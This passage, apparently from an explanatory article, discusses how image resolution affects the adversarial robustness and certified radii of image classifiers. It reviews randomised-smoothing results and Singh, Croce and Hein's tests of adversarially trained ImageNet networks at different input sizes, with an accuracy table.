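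An attack gives only an upper bound on the safe radius around an image, so it helps to compare these results with provable safe radii, which are lower bounds. Cohen and colleagues argued that, in randomised smoothing, larger versions of an image should tolerate more noise, and Blum and colleagues confirmed this with enlarged CIFAR-10 images.

Kumar and colleagues call this scenario artificial because people use high-resolution images mainly for tasks that would be difficult at low resolution. If extra pixels made images more tolerant of noise, a network should recognise ImageNet photographs more reliably than CIFAR-10 images at the same noise level, and get larger certified radii. They found no substantial increase. But ImageNet is harder to classify because it has 1,000 classes instead of 10. That difficulty could cancel a benefit from higher resolution, so the comparison doesn't rule one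 out. A cleaner test would apply smoothing to the same photographs at several sizes, as in the 2026 study.

### Raising the resolution after training

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, trained networks on attacked photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, with an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, and tested them without retraining at sizes from 192 to 384 pixels. All eight networks were most robust at 256 or 288 pixels, with gains of 0.2 to 2.2 percentage points, although the researchers had expected a fixed ℓ∞ radius to make the attacker stronger at larger sizes. The table gives the accuracy of their largest convolutional network.

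| Test size in pixels | No attack | Attack radius 4/255 | Attack radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 74.1% | 53.0% | 29.5% |
| 224 | 75.9% | 56.1% | 30.4% |
| 256 | 76.9% | 57.3% | 31.0% |
| 288 | 77.7% | 57.2% | 29.8% |
| 320 | 77.2% | 56.6% | 27.9% |

Most of the gain comes from better accuracy without an attack, which ordinary ImageNet networks can also get from a higher test resolution. At a radius of 4/255, the attack lowered accuracy by almost the same amount at both resolutions, 19.8 points at 224 pixels and 19.6 at 256. At 8/255, the drop grew from 45.5 points at 224 pixels to 49.3 at 320, and this increase outweighed the improvement in accuracy without an attack.

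For ℓ2 attacks, Singh and colleagues kept the allowed change per pixel constant by increasing the attack radius in proportion to the image's side length, starting from 2 at 224 pixels. Higher resolution then brought only marginal gains, but the networks that begin with several small convolutions kept nearly the same robust accuracy at much larger sizes.
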